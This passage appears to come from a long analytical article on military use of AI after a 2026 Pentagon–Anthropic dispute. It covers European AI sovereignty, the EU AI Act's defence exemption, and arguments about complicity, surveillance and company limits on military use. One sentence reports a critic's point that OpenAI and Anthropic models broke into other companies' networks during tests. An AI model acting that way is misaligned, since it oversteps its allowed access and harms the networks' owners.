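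The administration called the order a security measure unrelated to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although Hegseth publicly linked the two. By the time Washington lifted the controls, supporters of European AI had their best example of the risk of depending on foreign technology. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a Berlin conference on 30 June that someone else could switch off the technology the German economy runs on, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He said Europe needed to be able to train and run its own powerful models.

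On 19 June, between the American order and its repeal, France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defense AI an "essential security interest", on a par with nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The status allows exceptional purchasing methods under EU law, which Vautrin said could cut some delays from months to weeks. *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (Ministère des Armées, 2026) discusses controlling the dependencies France accepts but does not mention the American order. The ministry had probably started preparing the change before 12 June.

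The contracts are weaker evidence than the speeches. France signed with Mistral in December 2025, before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan in April. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) connects Mistral's hopes of winning more government customers with fears heightened by the order. But Samsung, the new lead investor, is an electronics company, and Mistral's other big customers include Airbus, BMW and ASML, so industrial sales could explain the funding round just as well.

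European researchers disagreed about what to do next. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop capable models itself. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Mythos and proposed securing access through contracts tied to data center investments and backed by trade threats. Röttger's plan suits a cyber command, which needs the strongest model available, but it depends on the US government keeping its word under pressure. For translation and staff work, a weaker model that nobody can withdraw may be the better purchase.

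### Which law applies

The EU AI Act, the union's main law on AI, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the act's preamble describes public international law as a better framework for lethal force. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, if a ministry lends its planning assistant to the police for ordinary investigations, the act applies to that use. Mistral also sells its general-purpose models to banks and manufacturers, so supplying the army doesn't exempt it from the act's duties for model developers, such as documenting how a model works.

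The law of war, national law and each defense ministry's own policy govern military use of AI. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be legal before they use it. France, Germany, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have joined that treaty, while the United States and Israel have not. But each state reviews its own weapons, and a chatbot that drafts orders may not count as a weapon. In 2021 France's defense ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomy under human command. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the French position is a policy and not a statute.

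### How these countries differ from the United States

Mistral and Helsing have had no public staff campaigns like those at Google. People who join Helsing know that it makes weapons, and Mistral's staff have heard their chief executive openly defend military sales. The loudest protest against Helsing came in 2025 from Massive Attack and other bands, which moved to take their songs off Spotify because its co-founder, Daniel Ek, had invested in Helsing and co-chairs its board. The objections of DeepMind's London staff suggest that Europeans are no less opposed to military work, and that they object when their employer once promised not to do it.

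American developers publish more limits than European ones. OpenAI names three uses that its Pentagon contracts forbid, whereas Mistral lets customers decide how to use its self-hosted models. France has therefore not needed a clause allowing any lawful use, at least with Mistral, and French citizens worried about surveillance must rely on the law and the courts. Tech.eu's *European defencetech leader Helsing secures $1.8B Series E at $18B valuation* (2026) describes Helsing's systems as keeping people responsible for key decisions, a design goal that does not bind buyers.

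The French defense ministry has less choice of supplier than the Pentagon. It can run open-weight models from anywhere for routine work and keep using any Mistral models it already holds. But if Mistral failed or fell too far behind, the ministry would have no other French developer of similar size to replace it, whereas the Pentagon replaced Claude with other American models in about seven months. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, thinks Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants Europe to have several providers, partly because companies may stop publishing their weights. A country with only one domestic supplier can lose it quickly, as Aleph Alpha's retreat showed.

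## Should AI developers work for militaries?

Developers and their staff take three main positions on military work. Mistral lets the armies it supplies choose the uses. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon but set limits on use, and lost the business over two of them. The Google employees who signed an open letter in April wanted their company to refuse classified work. Each position rests partly on moral principle and partly on factual assumptions, and events since 2018 have tested some of those assumptions.

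### Defending democracies

The usual case for supplying the military has three premises:

1. A state may use force to defend its people.
2. AI will affect whether a democracy can defend itself against countries that also have it.
3. Only a few companies can build the best models.

It concludes that those companies may supply democratic armed forces, and perhaps should.

Few people reject the first premise. Maitland (1998) wrote in *The Ethics of the International Arms Trade* that anyone who isn't a pacifist can easily justify, in theory, a country's right to make or buy weapons. Amodei considers the defense of democracies with AI existentially important, and OpenAI wants the people defending the United States "to have the best tools". Hassabis told an interviewer, in remarks Turner reproduces, that people can no longer take the victory of democratic values for granted.

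The argument fits OpenAI's project with Anduril to spot drones approaching US troops much better than it fits the capture of Venezuela's president, in which the Pentagon reportedly used Claude. A developer that accepts any lawful use supplies both kinds of operation. Christensen's *Arming the Outlaws* makes a related point about dictatorships, whose weapons let them oppress people but also fend off attackers. A democracy's weapons can likewise serve aggression as well as defense.

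Turner accepts the premises for the sake of argument but still rejects Google's contract. He says that even if democracies would lose without military AI, a company could supply it for most uses and withhold it for a few. The argument therefore justifies supplying some military AI, but not for every use the law permits.

### If we don't, somebody else will

The replacement argument claims that a refusal achieves nothing:

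1. If this company refuses, the military will get a similar model from a rival.
2. The rival will take less care.

So supplying the model does no extra harm and may prevent some. OpenAI came close to saying this when it defended its 2026 agreement by comparing its guardrails with those of other companies.

Politicians have long used the first premise to defend arms exports. After Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it elsewhere. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses a case by the philosopher Victor Tadros that shows why this defense may not be enough. A soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveler some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but accepting would surely be wrong. Christensen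 notes that arms sellers differ from the traveler because they usually don't intend anyone's death.

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) responds more directly to the excuse that a rival would make the sale anyway. He argues that sellers are responsible for their own sales in a way that they aren't for their rivals', so they can cite a rival's sales as a justification only if they sold in order to prevent them. By that standard, the excuse does little to justify Anthropic's work, because Anthropic reached the Pentagon's classified networks before its rivals and so had hardly anyone to displace there. Google signed after OpenAI and xAI, so a rival probably would have done the work anyway. But Google told staff that it was proud of the work, and didn't say that it had signed to keep out a less careful company.

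Christensen adds that a seller would have to know whether rivals could deliver goods of the same quality and quantity at the same time and price. He also explains in The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified?* that an extra supplier can push prices down, and that the other suppliers might change their minds. Employees of Google and OpenAI were counting on such a change in February 2026, when they jointly urged their companies to hold to Anthropic's limits. Christensen was writing about sales to oppressive regimes, but these points apply to any buyer.

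Google's exit from Project Maven is the best available test of whether a refusal changes what the Pentagon gets. Palantir took over, the budget grew, and Maven became the Pentagon's main command software. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports on interviews with people at AI firms about working with the Pentagon. Nearly all of them raised ethics, but none called it an absolute "deal breaker", and most said their own firms would accept any use it required.

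This evidence supports the first premise for 2018 but can't settle it for today's models. Google was easy to replace on Maven because it was a subcontractor supplying tools based on its free software, whereas replacing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months. Nobody can know how good Maven would have been with Google's engineers. The interviews also show what people expected their firms to do, and within months Anthropic had made two particular uses a deal breaker.

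Google's exit in 2018 changed how the Pentagon saw the company. In March 2026 some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of the exit, according to a New York Times report that Turner reproduces. Some feared that the company might leave again, but the Pentagon still signed with it.

### Influence from the inside

Hassabis believes influence over safety comes from being present when people make decisions. After DeepMind failed to win a semi-independent structure within Google, he chose to build trust inside the company, so that "you are now at the table" when a safety problem arises. Developers can make the same argument about the Pentagon. OpenAI said it would join a working group that the Pentagon planned with leaders of the AI companies.

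Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let AI companies decide what counts as a risk when lives are at stake. She also pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and doubted that the two companies were fit to design guardrails for the military.

The contracts of 2026 are a test of whether AI developers can keep limits on the use of their models by working with militaries. Anthropic's two bans on uses of Claude held from 2024, when the Pentagon began using the model, until early 2026, when the Pentagon excluded the company for keeping them. OpenAI got some limits into its contract and strengthened the one on surveillance days later, after staff and customers protested.

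Google got weaker terms. According to press reports that Turner reproduces, its contract requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and gives it no right to veto lawful operations. The contract's only restriction on surveillance and autonomous weapons is the phrase "should not be used", which Turner considers non-binding. He notes that Hassabis held a position of influence throughout.

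Google's internal checks did affect one project. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw, though Google officially cited a lack of resources. The reviewers knew what they were judging because the contest was for a specific weapon, but an any-lawful-use clause doesn't require anyone to tell them about future weapons.

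Taking part in defense work didn't guarantee firm limits. But companies that negotiated over limits got at least some wording on them, while xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, has announced none. The contracts can't show what the Pentagon would have demanded if no cautious company had been negotiating, or how much of OpenAI's improvement came from its own influence rather than the protests.

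### Complicity in unseen harm

Turner thinks a developer can share the blame for harm it never hears about. His argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who knowingly helps another person do wrong needs a justification.
2. A developer that accepts any lawful use on a classified network can foresee wrongful uses but gives up the means to detect them.
3. Choosing not to know is no excuse.

As he puts it, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, published in *In These Times*, describes other technology workers who have risked their jobs because they feared being complicit in war crimes.

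The second premise matches what happened in Iran. Turner notes that even Amodei can't say whether the military used Claude in a strike that hit a girls' school there. Anthropic still had its two limits at the time, so a developer may not know how the military uses its model even when its contract is stricter than the law.

Philosophers disagree about whether complicity requires a causal contribution to the wrong. Gardner thinks it does, though a contribution counts even if the wrongdoer could have managed without it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, thinks that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm deserve blame whether or not they causally contribute to it.

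An officer might ask a model to rank targets, ignore the answer and order an unlawful strike. On Gardner's view, the developer isn't complicit because the model didn't help. On Lawson's view, the developer might be complicit if it knowingly took part in the larger effort. If the officer did use the ranking, the developer contributed on both views. On a Secret network, the developer can't tell whether the officer used the ranking, so it may be unable to find out whether it has done anything that needs justifying.

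The complicity objection applies only if there is a wrong to be complicit in, and much of what Pentagon staff do with chatbots is paperwork. Without some further test, the objection would also cover the companies that sell the army its trucks and email. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of a 2013 framework, a person can be complicit without being blameworthy, for example if they acted under coercion or to prevent a greater evil.

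A complicit developer therefore has to justify its involvement, and the justification depends on what it knew and what else it could have done. Good engineering alone isn't enough to justify it. In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, MacIntosh (2022) doubts that weapons makers can settle such questions by following their professional codes, because people also have duties to values that the codes don't cover.

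### Unreliable models and outdated law

Amodei argues that models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that a company shouldn't knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), who work on law, politics, ethics and engineering, agree in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that language models may not be ready for anything as varied and unstable as war.

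Tests of military models give some support to the concern that they are unreliable. Even the best model in the ARMOR 2025 test got about one legal question in twenty wrong. But the test didn't compare models with tired staff officers, which is the comparison a commander needs.

Amodei's argument would also lose its force if models improved. He writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the department didn't accept.

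The same worry applies beyond Anthropic's ban. Dorsey and colleagues point out that the ban might still allow a model to pick targets for a person to approve, which they think also threatens human judgment. The Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) warns that flexible rules on AI use weaken human judgment in ways that are hard to notice and harder to reverse. If an officer approves a mistaken target without checking it, the result is the same as if an autonomous weapon had chosen it. So Amodei's reason supports a stricter limit than the one Anthropic demanded.

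The argument about surveillance applies however good the models are, and better models make it stronger. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology call the promise of lawful use "cold comfort" in the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They write that privacy law is decades behind the technology and that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

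The brief gives examples from the Pentagon. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. Other military customers bought location data from a company whose code was in popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that information like this "would be top secret sensitive" if agencies had collected it by traditional methods.

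This is the best-documented argument for a use limit, because the Pentagon already buys the data and the legal gap exists. The brief doesn't show that the Pentagon has run such data through a frontier model. It supports banning one use, but not refusing to supply the military altogether.

Anthropic's version of the limit on mass surveillance covers only Americans. Dorsey and colleagues observe that it presumably allows mass surveillance of everyone else. Many signers of Turner's petition to Jeff Dean opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere, but left that position out to improve their chances of success. Turner now regrets the omission.

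### Arms competition and dependence

Critics also worry that supplying one army with AI pushes its rivals to adopt AI faster, and that each army tests it less as a result. They argue that this makes war more likely to go wrong for everyone, including the developer's own country. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a pledge that called lethal autonomous weapons "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual". Dorsey and colleagues feared that if Anthropic gave in, the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could stall, and other companies would conclude that responsible design isn't rewarded.

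Hegseth's January memorandum fits this account, since he accepted the risks of imperfect AI for the sake of speed. But he wrote it before OpenAI and Google signed their classified agreements, so the companies' willingness can't have been its only cause. The Chinese military was also buying commercial models, according to Anthropic. One company's refusal would probably slow the competition very little, so the argument supports an agreement among governments, or at least among developers, much better than it supports refusing alone.

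One worry is that a company dependent on the government's goodwill may gradually give up the safety commitments that made it seem a trustworthy supplier. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* predicts that commercial opportunity will prevail over ideals, perhaps without the companies noticing.

Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling catastrophic risks, on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Dorsey and colleagues connect the change with the dispute, but they don't show that the Pentagon caused it. The timing suggests a link, though the policy doesn't cover contract limits on surveillance or weapons.

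Better evidence comes from *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), which reports that Anthropic acknowledged its published constitution for Claude doesn't govern military deployments. This gives the Pentagon less reason to fear that the constitution would interfere with operations. It also weakens Anthropic's case for being the responsible supplier, because the best-known statement of Claude's values didn't apply where mistakes could do the most harm.

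Anthropic's refusal in February is the strongest evidence against the worry about dependence. The company gave up the Pentagon's business, and risked much more, rather than drop its last two bans. But it had already agreed to drop its other restrictions, so the pressure had some effect.

### A private veto?

Supplying with limits is a compromise, and people attack it from both sides. Those who want no limits make a democratic argument:

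1. People whom voters can remove should decide how a country uses force.
2. A use limit contains words that someone has to interpret.
3. If the supplier has a say in what they mean, an unelected company makes part of the decision.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, says that applying a rule against targeting innocent civilians, for example, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. He thinks the government should make those decisions (Wiblin, 2026, *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*). In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) objects to leaving control of operations to a "private permission structure". Her colleague Thayer calls Anthropic's position a "private veto", but accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

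Thayer's concession matters because refusing to sell and controlling use after a sale are different acts. When a company refuses to sell, the government loses one option before anyone depends on it, and can still buy elsewhere, build its own model or change the law. But a company that could switch off or alter a model in use would have a veto in the full sense, because it could interrupt an operation that soldiers had already planned around the model.

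Anthropic's bans were in between. The Pentagon had accepted them in a contract, and Anthropic couldn't access the installed copies to enforce them. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the contract also kept Anthropic from cutting the military off suddenly, and that the government then accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI. Limits like these resemble a refusal to sell for one purpose.

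The charge that a developer can veto military decisions is stronger when the military has only one supplier. In February 2026 Claude was the Pentagon's main classified model, and the department couldn't replace it before the war with Iran began. Michael said Anthropic had offered to make an exception by telephone. That arrangement would have been even closer to a veto. The Pentagon has since reduced the problem by bringing in several suppliers.

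Wiblin replies to Luckey that democracy means voters choose the leaders who decide on national security, not that anyone must sell those leaders whatever they ask for. Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, likewise defends a company's freedom to turn down a defense contract. The Pentagon is equally free to reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere. Punishing the company across the whole government goes further, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the record behind that punishment "slim".

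Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company limits on military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. The poll weakens the claim that such limits go against public opinion, but it doesn't give Anthropic a mandate, since voters elect Congress to write such rules and Congress hasn't done so.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will let a private company control it, so Anthropic had to submit or face destruction. Wiblin replies that predicting what powerful people will do doesn't make their actions right. He adds that a government that feared private control of AI would have acted against the whole industry, but this one punished only Anthropic and signed contracts with its rivals.

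### Limits that nobody can check

Critics on the other side think the limits offer less protection than they appear to. Dorsey and colleagues call Anthropic's guardrails "quite minimal" and say that their ethical worth may depend on how lawyers interpret them. The developer can't see whether officers follow even a clear rule on a classified network. A company that advertises such a rule may reassure its staff and customers without changing anything the military does.

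This objection is in tension with the private-veto objection. A limit that the supplier can't enforce is hardly a veto, but giving the supplier the power to enforce it would make the veto charge more plausible. OpenAI's filters and cleared staff might catch a breach that Anthropic would have missed, but they would also give OpenAI the continuing control that Thayer opposes.

Turner proposed to Google that a neutral auditor, acceptable to both the company and the government, verify compliance with limits on targeting and on profiling people. His proposal would also have let the company see the government's legal reasoning before accepting a use as lawful, and drop the limits once Congress passed substantial laws of its own. An auditor would answer much of Luckey's objection, because the company would no longer judge its customer's conduct. It would also answer much of the complaint that nobody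 can check compliance. But the Pentagon would have to agree to give the auditor access, and Turner expected it to want no terms at all.
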